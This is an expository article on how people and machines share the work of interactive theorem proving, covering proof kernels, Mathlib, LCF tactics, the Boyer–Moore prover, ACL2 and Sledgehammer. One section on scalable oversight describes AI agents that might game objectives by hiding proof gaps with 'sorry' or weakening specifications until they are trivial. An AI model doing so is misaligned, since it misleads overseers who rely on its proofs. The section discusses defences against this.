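# Division of labour between human strategy and machine search in interactive theorem proving

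## What a proof assistant does, and the tasks a proof is made of

In interactive theorem proving, a person and a computer program build a mathematical proof together, and the proof is accepted only if it passes a small checking program. The result is a formal proof, written in a precise artificial language that permits only a fixed set of steps, so that a machine can verify it. Hales, in *Formal Proof*, requires every inference to be checked back to the axioms, with no appeal to intuition even where translating the intuition into logic would be routine. Proofs in journals, by contrast, skip routine steps and rely heavily on the reader.

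A proof assistant is a program that checks definitions, statements and proofs that people write in a formal language. Well-known examples are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed the first program for checking general mathematical proofs, Automath, in 1968. *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, by Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, describes a spectrum of automation, from a computer that only checks a detailed human proof to a powerful automatic prover with some human guidance. Practice has moved a long way toward the automatic end. In November 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) described research mathematicians whose papers a language model turns into Lean with little human input.

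### The kernel and the library

A proof assistant is a large piece of software, and large software has bugs. Designers usually deal with this by confining trust to a small part, the kernel, which checks every proof. The rest of the system can be complex and have bugs, because the kernel rejects any wrong step. Hales explains this with HOL Light, a deliberately minimal proof assistant whose kernel implements ten rules of inference and three axioms in fewer than 500 lines of code. One rule, roughly, lets you conclude *q* from *p* and *p = q*, and the others are similarly simple.

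Someone still has to vouch for the kernel. Hales acknowledges this but calls the problem manageable, because people can read 500 lines, and the same 500 lines check hundreds of thousands of lines of proof. By Hales's count in 2008, users of the leading systems had found about three to five bugs in each over 15 to 20 years. Some systems take a slightly different approach and output a complete proof that a much simpler program can check. Harrison calls this the de Bruijn criterion in *Formal Proof*, an article in the same 2008 journal issue.

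A proof assistant's library is the stock of definitions and proved theorems that new proofs may cite. Without one, every proof would start from the axioms. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has over two million lines and, by Taylor's account, covers most of undergraduate mathematics and much of graduate mathematics. Gaps in a library can affect which proof people choose to formalize. When Jeremy Avigad and colleagues formalized the prime number theorem in Isabelle in the early 2000s, they used the so-called elementary proof instead of the one through complex analysis because the library had no theory of integration (Avigad 2019, *Automated reasoning for the working mathematician*).

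### One theorem, eight tasks

There is no largest prime. To prove this, take any number *n* and let *p* be a prime factor of *n*! + 1, where *n*! is the product of the numbers from 1 to *n*. If *p* were at most *n*, it would divide *n*!. Since *p* also divides *n*! + 1, it would then divide the difference, which is 1, but no prime divides 1. Hence *p* is greater than *n*. For example, if *n* = 5, then *n*! + 1 is 121, whose only prime factor is 11.

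The first task is *choosing the question*, such as whether the primes run out. Programs have long contributed to this, although it looks like the most human part of mathematics. Hales mentions software that had produced over a thousand conjectures in graph theory by 2008.

The next task is *writing the definitions and the statement*. *Elementary Number Theory*, a tutorial chapter from the Lean community, states the theorem as `∀ n, ∃ p > n, Nat.Prime p`, which says that for every *n* there is a prime *p* greater than *n*. The formal statement is this line together with every definition it uses, chiefly that of a prime. Even this theorem can be stated in more than one way. The tutorial also states it as "no finite set contains all the primes", which then requires a proof that the two versions are equivalent. Mathlib uses *p* ≥ *n* instead of *p* > *n*. This is weaker for any single *n* (for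 *n* = 5, *p* can be 5 itself), but the two are equivalent when stated for all *n*, because one can apply the Mathlib version to *n* + 1.

A definition can also be wrong. Avigad's group proved quadratic reciprocity, a classical law about pairs of primes, and later found that under the library's definition of "prime", no integer was prime. The law is about all primes, so with no primes it was vacuously true. Trying to prove that there are infinitely many primes would have exposed the error at once, because that theorem requires primes to exist. The group's proof still worked after the definition was corrected. Wiedijk (2012) considered this kind of mismatch, between what a definition means and what its author thinks it means, the only serious risk left in mathematics checked with the best systems.

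Then somebody has to think of using *n*! + 1. This task, *choosing the route*, supplies the idea of the proof, and there are usually several possible routes. The same tutorial goes on to a second one, in which you multiply a finite set of primes together, add 1, and look at a prime factor of the result.

*Splitting the route into lemmas* breaks the idea into manageable pieces. The prime theorem needs the lemma that every number from 2 upwards has a prime factor. That lemma needs the fact that a natural number other than 0 and 1 is at least 2. The tutorial gives three proofs of this fact and remarks that such trivialities are often among the most annoying things to formalize. The main theorem then appears as a sketch with four gaps, each marked `sorry`, Lean's keyword for a missing proof. A file with `sorry` in it still compiles, so people can check that a plan would prove the theorem before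 they prove its parts. Large projects keep such plans in a document called a blueprint. Lean treats each gap as an extra axiom, so a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on will reveal gaps even in lemmas the theorem uses only indirectly.

The tutorial recommends three facts from the library to fill the four gaps: *n*! is positive, every positive number up to *n* divides *n*!, and a common divisor of two numbers divides their difference. *Choosing known facts* is easy with such a hint. Without one, the user has to find three lines among two million or guess the facts' names. Avigad, after more than fifteen years of formalizing, reported in 2019 that the most useful automation in daily work was tab completion, the editor feature that finishes a half-typed name.

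*Finding the steps* means combining those facts in exactly the form the system accepts, usually with tactics, which are commands that simplify or close a goal. Proofs that follow the same route can use different steps. Mathlib's proof takes about ten lines. *Number theory*, a chapter of an introductory Lean textbook, also starts from a prime factor *p* of *N*! + 1, but shows that *p* cannot divide *N*! by placing *N*! strictly between two neighbouring multiples of *p*. This takes around forty lines.

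The kernel does the *checking*, but *understanding* is a separate task, since a proof can pass the kernel without anyone understanding it. Harrison observes that a traditional proof must both compel belief and convey understanding, and that these aims can conflict because belief requires low-level detail while understanding requires high-level concepts. Taylor's practice supports this. Taylor lets a model formalize a result to learn quickly whether it is correct, but thinks that formalizing by hand, to Mathlib's standard, gives perhaps the deepest possible understanding of a theorem.

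The strategy of a proof consists of choosing the route and splitting it into lemmas, while the search consists of choosing known facts and finding the steps. In *Consult the Scholar*, a survey of AI in theorem proving, Averill (2026) describes the field's founding idea as a similar division, in which the person supplies intuition, strategy and key lemmas, and the machine does the tedious steps and the checking.

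As a library grows, some of what used to be strategy becomes search, even if the machine itself doesn't improve. Mathlib, for example, already has a function that returns the smallest prime factor of a number, and the tutorial avoids it only so that students learn something. For a reader who knows of that function, the lemma about prime factors is a known fact to look up.

### Finding a proof and checking one

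A program of 500 lines can check proofs that it could not find. Harrison explains this by coding formulas and proofs as numbers, so that Proves(*m*, *n*) means that *m* is a valid proof of the formula *n*. For any given *m* and *n*, a program can decide whether this holds by comparing each step of *m* with the permitted rules, and it always stops with a yes or a no.

Provable(*n*), however, means that there exists some *m* with Proves(*m*, *n*), and Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide this in general for first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", even with unlimited time and memory. A program can try *m* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which will eventually find a proof if *n* has one but will otherwise run forever. While it is running, the user can't tell which will happen. Cleverer methods are faster on many problems, but any method that finds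 a proof whenever one exists must also run forever on some inputs. Some restricted classes of problems, such as arithmetic with addition but no general multiplication, do have algorithms that always give a correct yes-or-no answer, and proof assistants use these all the time.

In practice, the number of candidate proofs is probably a bigger obstacle than undecidability, since people seldom try to formalize a theorem unless they already believe it has a proof. Over an alphabet of *k* symbols there are *k*^*L* strings of length *L*, so each extra symbol multiplies the number of candidates by *k*, and checking any one of them still means reading it through. Averill describes how the automatic provers of the 1960s made rapid progress and then ran into this exponential growth.

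Automatic search sometimes finds proofs that people have missed. In 1996 William McCune gave a general-purpose automatic prover the Robbins conjecture, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The program found a proof after running for eight days. Hales prints a reconstruction of it, a chain of unobvious substitutions in eight numbered lines that a patient student could work through, though doing so is tedious.

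The same asymmetry holds for human readers, who can check a proof they could not have devised. Harrison retells the story of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who came upon Pythagoras's theorem in an open copy of Euclid, swore that it was impossible, and followed the references back from proposition to proposition until he was convinced.

### Theorem proving as a test of oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the overseer cannot judge directly, and the term also covers proposed methods for doing so. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) emphasize that human attention is limited and training has to use it well, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) emphasize that the system may be better than its supervisors at most of what the task requires. *Efficient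 Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that trains a language model to decide, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a business has broken. Someone has to know whether the model's answers are right, but it is unreasonable to pay an expert to read all the pages for a single training label. The paper treats this as an interaction between a powerful, untrusted prover and a weak verifier.

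Theorem proving has always worked this way, so it is a natural place to test the idea. The producer of a proof may be far stronger than the checker, and the check does not depend on the producer's honesty. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a weaker judge, offers less. Guan and colleagues point out that its guarantee depends on one of the two systems arguing for the truth. The legal example also needs human judgement during verification, whereas a kernel can check whether each step is valid without it.

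In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents write all the code and proofs, and the design assumes that any agent may be wrong or may game its objective. For instance, an agent could leave a gap in a proof with `sorry`, or weaken a specification (the formal statement of what a program must do) until it is trivial. Mechanical checks can catch a `sorry`, but the project relies on people to catch a weakened specification, and it trusts a specification only after human review. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* similarly separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", meaning that users should check them as if somebody were trying to deceive them. Even its strictest procedure leaves a person to judge what the theorem means.

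So the guarantee covers one of the eight tasks, and two machine-checked proofs in the same library can have very different histories. We can describe a proof's history by who did each task, what the check relied on, and what a person still had to read.

The first known proof of Mathlib's theorem that there are infinitely many primes is in Euclid's *Elements*, from about 300 BC. Modern contributors wrote the definitions, picked the facts and found the steps. The check rests on Lean's logic, the kernel that implements it and any axioms the proof uses. Someone who wants to rely on the theorem has to read its one-line statement and trace "prime" through every definition it depends on. They can skip the factorials, which occur only in the proof.

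## Edinburgh LCF and the Boyer–Moore prover in the 1970s

In Automath, de Bruijn's proof checker from 1968, the user writes out every step. Each formula *b* has a type, TRUE(*b*), whose members are the proofs of *b*, and the rules of logic are functions on these proofs. For example, Automath texts have a function `modpon` for modus ponens, the rule that derives *c* from *b* and *b* ⇒ *c* ("*b* implies *c*"). If `asp1` is a proof of *b* and `asp2` is a proof of *b* ⇒ *c*, then `modpon(b, c, asp1, asp2)` is a proof of *c*. The user writes that expression and the program checks that the types match.

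People got surprisingly far with Automath. According to Harrison and colleagues, the largest Automath text was a translation of Edmund Landau's textbook on the number systems. In *50 years of proof assistants*, Paulson (2025) recalls that the developers of later systems knew about Automath's real numbers while their own support for arithmetic was still weak.

In the early 1970s, two projects in Edinburgh automated more of the work of proving theorems, in nearly opposite ways. Robin Milner gave users proof steps that they could program and combine, but left them to choose which steps to use. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore built a prover that chose its own steps, so users could influence a proof only through the theorems they had proved beforehand.

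### Theorems as a protected type

Milner had started with automatic proof. In Swansea he wrote a prover and tried to verify programs with it by generating formulas that, if true, implied a program was correct. The prover couldn't prove them. He concluded that full automation could do very little and became more interested in "amplifying human intelligence".

Milner's first interactive system, Stanford LCF (1972), was a proof checker for a logic of recursive programs. The user stated a goal and split it into subgoals with a fixed set of commands. Gordon, who joined Milner's project in 1975, lists two problems with the system in *From LCF to HOL*: stored proofs used up the memory, and users couldn't easily add commands. Dozens of researchers shared the machine's memory of about a megabyte. In *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (2015), Gordon adds that users had to trust the code that split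 the goals.

For the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and throw away the proofs. Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early steps to make room for later ones. Without stored proofs, the system needed another way to guarantee that each theorem had been proved. Milner's solution was a new programming language, ML, in which theorems have their own type, `thm`. Any program can inspect a theorem, but only the functions for the axioms and rules of inference can create one.

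Modus ponens becomes a function `MP` of type `thm -> thm -> thm`. The notation Γ ⊢ *q* means that *q* follows from the assumptions Γ. Given the theorems Γ ⊢ *p* ⇒ *q* and Δ ⊢ *p*, `MP` returns Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ *q*. A user's program can call `MP` any number of times in any order, but ML's type checker will reject a program that simply declares "0 = 1" a theorem. So one has to trust ML and the code for the rules, but not the programs that users write on top.

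### Tactics

Rules of inference run forwards, from axioms to theorems, whereas people usually start with what they want to prove and work backwards. Milner's tactics connect the two directions. Slightly simplified, the types are:

```
goal       = formula list × formula
validation = thm list → thm
tactic     = goal → goal list × validation
```

A goal is a list of assumptions together with a formula to prove from them. It looks like a theorem, but it has a different type and anyone can make one. A tactic takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals and a function, called the validation, that turns theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the original goal. A tactic fails if it doesn't suit the goal.

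Suppose the assumptions are *p* and *p* ⇒ *q*, and the goal is *p* ∧ *q* ("*p* and *q*"). Three tactics, here called SPLIT, ASSUMPTION and CHAIN, are enough to prove the goal.

SPLIT breaks *p* ∧ *q* into the subgoals *p* and *q*. Its validation, P1, will combine theorems for *p* and *q* into a theorem for *p* ∧ *q*. The subgoal *p* is one of the assumptions, so ASSUMPTION solves it, returning no subgoals and a validation, P2, that needs no input. The other subgoal, *q*, is not an assumption, but *p* ⇒ *q* is, so CHAIN replaces *q* with *p* and returns a validation, P3, that applies `MP`. ASSUMPTION then solves this new subgoal *p* and returns the validation P4.

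At this point no goals are left, but LCF hasn't created a single theorem. That happens when it evaluates P1([P2([ ]), P3([P4([ ])])]) from the inside out:

- P4 produces *p* ⊢ *p*.
- P3 turns this into *p*, *p* ⇒ *q* ⊢ *q*.
- P2 produces *p* ⊢ *p* again.
- P1 joins the two into *p*, *p* ⇒ *q* ⊢ *p* ∧ *q*, which is what the user wanted.

Early users did this bookkeeping by hand. They kept subgoals in variables with names like `g_2_1_3` and applied the validations themselves, in reverse order.

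Milner also provided operators for combining tactics, which he called tacticals. `A THEN B` applies A and then applies B to every subgoal that A leaves. `A ORELSE B` tries A and, if A fails, tries B. `REPEAT A` keeps applying A until it fails. The proof above fits on one line:

`SPLIT THEN (ASSUMPTION ORELSE (CHAIN THEN ASSUMPTION))`

A user who doesn't want to work out which tactic goes where can instead write `REPEAT (ASSUMPTION ORELSE SPLIT ORELSE CHAIN)`, a very small search program that finds the same proof. This program can run forever. For example, if the goal is *p* and the only assumption is *p* ⇒ *p*, CHAIN keeps replacing *p* with *p*.

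Tactics can be wrong in worse ways. For example, a faulty SPLIT might reduce the goal *p* ∧ *q* to the single subgoal *p*. The user proves *p* and seems to be finished, but the validation fails because it needs two theorems and has only one. In general, a faulty tactic can waste the user's time or prove a true theorem other than the intended one, but it can't produce a false theorem, which is why users could write tactics so freely.

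The drawback is that an LCF system gives a sceptic no certificate to recheck. Paulson (2022) explains in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that such a system therefore fails the de Bruijn criterion, and the sceptic must trust the kernel. People still disagree about whether stored proofs are safer. Paulson (2026) defended Milner's design in *Why is it all in the kernel?* after a false proof had passed Lean's kernel.

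### Letting the machine choose the induction

Boyer and Moore had been working on resolution, the dominant method of automatic proof at the time. Their resolution prover could show that there is a list of length 3, but not that joining lists is associative, because that takes induction. An inductive proof about lists shows that a statement holds for the empty list, then that if it holds for a list, it still holds when the list has one more element. Moore and Wirth (2013), in *Automation of Mathematical Induction as part of the History of Logic*, report that until 1973 people considered induction too creative to automate. The hard part is choosing the induction variable and the cases to distinguish.

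In the autumn of 1972, Boyer and Moore took turns at a blackboard, proving theorems about small programs and explaining aloud why they took each step. After several months, they turned these explanations into a program, the Pure LISP Theorem Prover.

The main idea of the Boyer–Moore prover is that the definition of a function suggests which induction to use. Addition, for example, is defined by 0 + *y* = *y* and (*x* + 1) + *y* = (*x* + *y*) + 1. When *x* + *y* appears in a formula, the program tries to compute the sum but gets stuck, because *x* is unknown and the definition needs the number before *x*. The program records where it got stuck and does the induction on *x*.

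The program tries induction last. It first simplifies the formula as far as it can. It may then use an equation from the induction hypothesis to rewrite the goal, or replace a complicated expression with a variable. This replacement makes the statement more general, which can make it easier to prove by induction because the hypothesis is stronger too. Whenever one of these steps changes the formula, the program starts again with simplification. Boyer and Moore pictured this process as a waterfall in which formulas trickle down and split, and only the unproved pieces reach the pool at the bottom.

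The program never went back to try a different approach. In his thesis, Moore gives this as the main reason for its speed, about ten seconds for a typical theorem. But it also meant a single wrong guess could end a proof attempt. Moore and Wirth work through a theorem about the Ackermann function, whose definition uses recursion inside recursion. The program picks the right variables but the wrong cases, and fails. All the later Boyer–Moore provers succeed on it.

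### Steering by lemmas

The first version of the Boyer–Moore prover didn't let users supply lemmas. Moore wanted to show that a machine could prove properties of programs by itself, without "any taint of user supplied information". So every proof started from scratch, and the heuristics had to work down to the most elementary facts, which limited how complex a theorem the program could prove.

In 1974 Boyer and Moore changed the simplifier to use previously proved theorems as rewrite rules. After a user proves that *A* = *B*, the prover replaces *A* with *B* wherever *A* appears in later proofs. UT Austin's *The Boyer-Moore Theorem Prover (NQTHM)* calls this the most dramatic change in the prover's history, because the results now depended on the user. Once a proof attempt has started, the user can only watch or abort it, so the user guides the prover beforehand by choosing lemmas. A typical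 proof script is a list of lemmas with a few hints about how to use them.

The documentation of ACL2, which Boyer and Moore began in 1989 as a successor to their earlier prover, gives the example of proving that reversing a list does not change whether it contains duplicates. The theorem is `dupsp(rev(x)) = dupsp(x)`, where `rev` reverses a list and `dupsp` tests for duplicates.

ACL2 tries an induction and gets stuck. Call the first element of the list *a* and the rest *r*, so that reversing the list means reversing *r* and putting *a* at the end. ACL2 prints the formula it couldn't prove, which it calls a key checkpoint. In ordinary notation, we know that *a* is not in *r* and that `dupsp(rev(r)) = dupsp(r)`, and we have to show

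`dupsp(append(rev(r), [a])) = dupsp(r)`.

The left side has an element at the end of a list, and ACL2 has no rule about what `dupsp` does there. This suggests a first lemma: if *e* is not in *x*, then adding *e* to the end of *x* doesn't change `dupsp`. ACL2 fails to prove this too, and the new checkpoint involves membership in two lists joined together. So the user first proves another lemma, that an element is in the joined list exactly when it is in at least one of the two parts. ACL2 then proves the first lemma.

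The user then retries the main theorem, and it fails with the same checkpoint. The new lemma matches the formula, but it applies only if *a* is not in `rev(r)`, and ACL2 has only the fact that *a* is not in *r*. A human reader would hardly notice the difference. The user now proves that a reversed list has the same members as the original, and ACL2 can then prove the main theorem.

The machine found every induction and every step here, while the user supplied three lemmas. The user could more or less read these lemmas off the failed attempts, so even they were partly the machine's work. ACL2 also has a debugging tool that reports which condition of a lemma failed, and in this example it leads to the last lemma without much thought. The theorem is small, but it shows that the user and the machine can work out together how to split a proof into lemmas.

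A failed attempt can also mean that the conjecture is false. In an example from Northeastern University lecture notes, the user asks ACL2 to prove that reversing *x* twice gives back *x*. ACL2 gets stuck trying to show that anything without elements is the empty list, which is false for the number 5. The conjecture holds once the user adds the condition that *x* is a list.

The form of a lemma matters too, because ACL2 uses equations from left to right. The lemma about reversed lists lets it replace "*e* is in `rev(x)`" with the simpler "*e* is in *x*". If the user states the lemma the other way round, ACL2 adds one `rev` after another until it runs out of resources. Kaufmann and Moore (2023) write in *Advances in ACL2 Proof Debugging Tools* that ACL2 users generally see many failed proof attempts.

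### The price of each design

Users of the Boyer–Moore prover can't make it unsound by choosing bad lemmas, since it has to prove each lemma before using it. But this assumes the prover is correct, and the prover has no small kernel to catch its mistakes. An error in the simplifier or the code for induction could let a false theorem through. Boyer and Moore wrote every line of the 1980s version themselves and told users that "every bug in it is ours alone". UT Austin's *A Computational Logic for Applicative Common Lisp (ACL2)* puts the size of ACL2 at 5 megabytes, compared with 500 lines for HOL Light's kernel.

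The first version also relied on its users to define only recursive functions that eventually stop, and didn't check that they did. If someone defines *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + 1, which never stops, then subtracting *f*(*x*) from both sides gives 0 = 1. By 1979 the prover required a termination proof before it accepted a definition.

In return, users got much more automation. Gordon acknowledges that ACL2 can automatically prove theorems that take many manual steps in a tactic-based system. Some of that strength comes from its restricted logic, which has no "for all" or "there exists" inside formulas, so the comparison doesn't show how much automation is lost by using a small kernel. A better test came when researchers rebuilt the core Boyer–Moore heuristics as a tactic in HOL, a descendant of LCF, where every step went through the kernel. The result couldn't compete with ACL2 in generality or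 performance.

An ACL2 script reads like an outline of the proof, because it lists the intermediate statements and omits most of the steps between them. A traditional LCF script instead lists the steps without the formulas they produce. Harrison and colleagues print one for the irrationality of √2 and admit that even its author finds it hard to follow without running it. They compare reading such a script to following a chess game from the list of moves without seeing the board.

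During the 1990s, users of LCF-style systems programmed resolution and several other automatic methods on top of the kernel, combining strong search with a small trusted core. These methods were laborious to program and sometimes slow, which is partly why hammers later used outside provers for the search and rebuilt only the finished proof inside the system.

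## Sledgehammer and the automation of small steps

Around 2000, the best automatic provers could find proofs that built-in tactics could not, but few users of proof assistants benefited much from them. To call one, a user had to collect every fact the proof might need and restate the problem in first-order logic, which could take hours, and the prover might still fail. *Sledgehammer: some history, some tips* (Paulson, 2022) credits the idea of a better link between the two kinds of system to Andrei Voronkov, the architect of the automatic prover Vampire. Paulson's group in Cambridge wanted a tool for Isabelle that needed almost no work from the user, did not depend on the outside provers being correct and returned ordinary Isabelle text. They released it in 2007 as Sledgehammer, and people now call similar tools hammers.

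### One goal, from click to proof

Paulson and Blanchette, in *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* (2010), give the example of a small theorem about lists, `length (tl xs) ≤ length xs`. Here `tl xs` is the tail of `xs`, the list without its first element, and the tail of the empty list is empty. The theorem is that taking the tail of a list never makes it longer. The user states the theorem and runs Sledgehammer with one click.

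Sledgehammer starts with premise selection. Isabelle had around 10,000 theorems at the time, and the provers could solve only trivial problems if they received hundreds of irrelevant ones. *Hammering towards QED* (Blanchette, Kaliszyk and colleagues, 2016), a survey of hammers, describes Sledgehammer's original filter, which gives each fact a score of roughly *r*/(*r* + *i*), where *r* is the number of symbols in the fact that the filter already counts as relevant and *i* is the number of other symbols in it. The filter accepts the facts with the best scores, adds their symbols to the relevant ones and scores the remaining facts again.

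In the example, the relevant symbols are at first `length`, `tl` and ≤. One library fact is that dropping *n* elements from a list leaves the empty list exactly when the list's length is at most *n*. Two of its symbols are relevant (`length` and ≤) and two are not ("drop" and the empty list), so it scores 1/2. Another is that appending the empty list to *xs* gives *xs*. This fact scores 0 at first, but rises to 1/2 once the filter has accepted the fact about dropping, because the empty list then counts as relevant. The real filter also gives unusual symbols more weight.

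Sledgehammer then translates the problem into first-order logic. Isabelle's logic has types and lets functions take other functions as arguments, while standard first-order logic has no types and doesn't allow such arguments. For instance, if *F* is a variable that stands for a function, first-order logic doesn't allow *F*(0), so Sledgehammer writes `app(F, 0)`, where `app` is an ordinary function symbol that means "apply". The list theorem doesn't need `app`, so apart from its types it stays almost the same.

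Sledgehammer then sends the problem to several provers in parallel, originally E, SPASS and Vampire. These provers assume that the goal is false and look for a contradiction. Vampire found one using five facts from the library. Turned round into a direct proof, the argument goes like this:

- The tail of the empty list is empty.
- Joining the empty list to the end of *xs* gives *xs*.
- So the empty list is what remains after you drop length(*xs*) elements from *xs*, and the tail of what remains is empty.
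- You can take the tail before dropping the elements instead of afterwards, so dropping length(*xs*) elements from `tl xs` also leaves the empty list.
- If dropping *n* elements leaves nothing, there were at most *n* elements. So `tl xs` has at most length(*xs*) elements.

A person would probably just say that the tail is one element shorter, or the same length if the list is empty.

Provers often use facts they don't need, so Sledgehammer can minimize the list of facts by removing one at a time and rerunning the prover. In the most extreme case that Böhme and Nipkow report in *Sledgehammer: Judgement Day* (2010), this reduced the list from 52 facts to 3.

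Isabelle's kernel still hasn't checked anything. The developers first tried to replay the outside proofs step by step, but this worked for only a handful, so they kept only the names of the facts those proofs used. Isabelle's own prover, Metis, produces proofs that the kernel checks. Metis is much weaker than Vampire, but it can usually find a proof when given only the few relevant facts. For the list theorem, the user gets a single line to insert, which calls `metis` with the names of the five facts. Vampire has in effect served as a second, very precise premise selector. Sledgehammer used Christoph Weidenbach's prover SPASS in the same way, and Paulson heard that Weidenbach was shocked by this.

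### Why a faulty translation was good enough

Until 2011, Sledgehammer left out most type information when it translated a problem. Including all of it made the content harder for the provers to find, and Böhme and Nipkow found that it lowered the success rate by around 10%. But without types, the provers can prove things that are false. For example, every truth value is either true or false. Without the type, this becomes "everything is either true or false", so at least two of the numbers 0, 1 and 2 must be equal. From this contradiction, a prover can derive any goal. Sledgehammer left out facts of this form, but other facts could still lead to invalid proofs.

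Josef Urban ran MaLARea, a system that learns from its own earlier proofs, on Sledgehammer's test problems. MaLARea proved all of them because it had found a contradiction in the translated library and used it repeatedly. Paulson and Blanchette admit that Sledgehammer worked only because its filter usually selected too few facts to produce a contradiction.

None of this could put a false theorem into Isabelle, since the outside proof was only a hint and Metis had to find a proof that the kernel accepted. But the user might wait for nothing, or miss a real proof because a prover had found a bogus one first. In Böhme and Nipkow's tests, Metis failed on about 10% of the outside proofs. In two thirds of these cases it ran out of time, and in the rest either the outside proof or Metis's own attempt had confused the types. So type errors spoiled only about 3% of the proofs, a smaller loss than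 including all the types caused.

The same safeguard also protects against bugs in the provers. Paulson and Blanchette were interested in adding the prover Gandalf, even though it was known to be unsound, but didn't because its output didn't show clearly which facts it had used. Researchers have since found translations that are both compact and sound, and Paulson reports that the problem has gone completely.

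### How many goals it proves

Böhme and Nipkow tested Sledgehammer on 1,240 goals from seven Isabelle theories, on topics including Arrow's impossibility theorem, a security protocol and the fundamental theorem of algebra. People had written all seven without Sledgehammer. The test included every goal in them, even the 72 that need induction, which the outside provers can't do. Three provers ran in parallel for up to 120 seconds, and Metis then had 30 seconds. Sledgehammer proved 48% of the goals overall, from 18% in the theory about Fourier transforms to 63% in the one about the fundamental theorem of algebra. Running all three provers together for five seconds proved as many goals as running the best one alone for two minutes.

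Many of these goals were easy, though, and users care more about the others. Böhme and Nipkow called a goal trivial if its existing proof was a single standard tactic with no extra facts. By this definition, 53 out of every 100 goals were trivial. Sledgehammer proved about 45 out of 100, but 64% of those were trivial, so it proved about 16 of the 47 nontrivial goals, or roughly 34%.

Later that year, Paulson and Blanchette ran the same benchmark again with newer software and a fourth prover. They reported 38% for the nontrivial goals, but they had also changed the definition of "trivial". They ran the standard tactics on every goal and counted it as trivial if one of them worked, which made only about a third of the goals trivial. The rise from 34% to 38% therefore reflects both a better tool and a different definition. The overall rates, which rose from 48% to 52%, are a better comparison.

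Desharnais-Schäfer and Blanchette (2025), in *Sledgehammering Without ATPs*, tested a hammer that selects facts as usual but passes them to Isabelle's built-in methods instead of outside provers ("ATPs"). They took 250 goals from each of 20 Isabelle formalizations, 5,000 in total. The outside provers had 30 seconds per goal. Thirteen built-in methods ran for two seconds at a time, with 0 to 64 selected facts.

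| What ran | Goals proved |
|---|---|
| Built-in methods with no selected facts | 28.5% |
| Built-in methods with 0 to 64 selected facts | 46.8% |
| Outside provers (the usual Sledgehammer) | 72.1% |
| Outside provers and built-in methods with 0 to 64 facts | 74.6% |

Selecting facts raised the share of goals that the built-in methods proved from 28.5% to 46.8%, so a good part of a hammer's value comes from premise selection alone. But these methods can't handle many facts, while external provers can handle hundreds. In *Sledgehammering Without ATPs*, Isabelle's main automatic tactic, `auto`, proved 28.5% of the goals when given 8 facts and only 7.9% when given 64.

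The figures of 34%, 38% and 72.1% are not comparable enough to show a trend. The 2025 figure includes easy goals, so the closer 2010 figures are 48% and 52%, but the goals, time limits, provers and computers still differed. By 2025 people had also been writing Isabelle proofs with Sledgehammer for 18 years, and they had probably cut many of the goals to a size that it could handle. A better measure of progress is the 70% that Blanchette and colleagues report for 2013, on a slightly updated version of the 2010 benchmark.

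### What users do instead

Before Sledgehammer, Isabelle users whose automatic tactics failed had to remember the names of lemmas and use obscure commands to rearrange assumptions or apply a rule in a particular place. With Sledgehammer, they can usually state an intermediate claim and try again. This works well with Isar, Isabelle's language for structured proofs. Unlike an LCF-style script, an Isar proof states the intermediate formulas, so people can read the claims and skip the `metis` lines.

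Paulson and Blanchette give an example from measure theory. The user wants to show that if a set *x* belongs to a certain family, so does its complement. Sledgehammer proves two intermediate claims, that *x* is a subset of the whole space and that the complement of the complement of *x* is *x*. A standard tactic then proves the conclusion. A textbook would hardly mention either claim, but both are much closer to ordinary mathematics than the commands they replace.

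In January 2010, Cambridge began teaching Isabelle this way. The 12-lecture course left out almost all the low-level tactics that people had relied on for nearly 20 years. Students saw the outline of a proof with `sorry` in the gaps and learned to fill each gap with Sledgehammer or another automatic tactic. Several went on to write complex, well-structured proofs, and their teachers assured them that submitting work largely generated by Sledgehammer wasn't cheating. Paulson and Blanchette think beginners benefit most. This is a teacher's impression, not the result of a controlled study, but it makes sense because experts already know many of the lemma names.

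Users still have to find the claims. In 2014 the mathematician Lasse Rempe-Gillen challenged people to formalize a student exercise. The exercise is to show that if *f* is a continuous function on the real numbers with *f*(*x*) > *x* for every *x*, then applying *f* repeatedly to any starting number gives a sequence that goes to infinity. The usual proof is that the sequence increases, so it either goes to infinity or has a limit *L*, but then *f*(*L*) = *L*, which is impossible.

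Blanchette and colleagues tried Sledgehammer on each of the 16 goals in an Isabelle version of this proof, and it proved 11, including *f*(*L*) = *L* and the final contradiction. It failed on the theorem as a whole. It also couldn't show directly that the sequence increases, but it could prove the pieces of that argument once a person had set up an induction.

Formalizing the exercise also exposed a mistake in it. The exercise doesn't say that *f* is continuous, and it's false without that assumption. For example, if *f*(*x*) is *x*/2 for negative *x* and *x* + 1 otherwise, the sequence starting at −1 converges to 0 instead of going to infinity.

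When Sledgehammer fails, the user usually gets less information than ACL2's checkpoints provide, because the external provers typically time out. Paulson advises users to simplify the goal and run Sledgehammer on what is left, or to think of a fact that follows from the assumptions and might help. The developers had expected people to keep working while Sledgehammer ran in the background, but users mostly stopped and waited, hoping it would find a proof for them.

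### The Robbins problem

Automatic provers occasionally proved whole theorems that had defeated people, as McCune's program EQP did with the Robbins problem in 1996. The problem concerns an operation + and an operation *n*, which behave like "or" and "not". Suppose that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter, and that

*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*.

Herbert Robbins conjectured that all the laws of Boolean algebra follow from three axioms, but neither he nor the logician Alfred Tarski and his students could prove it.

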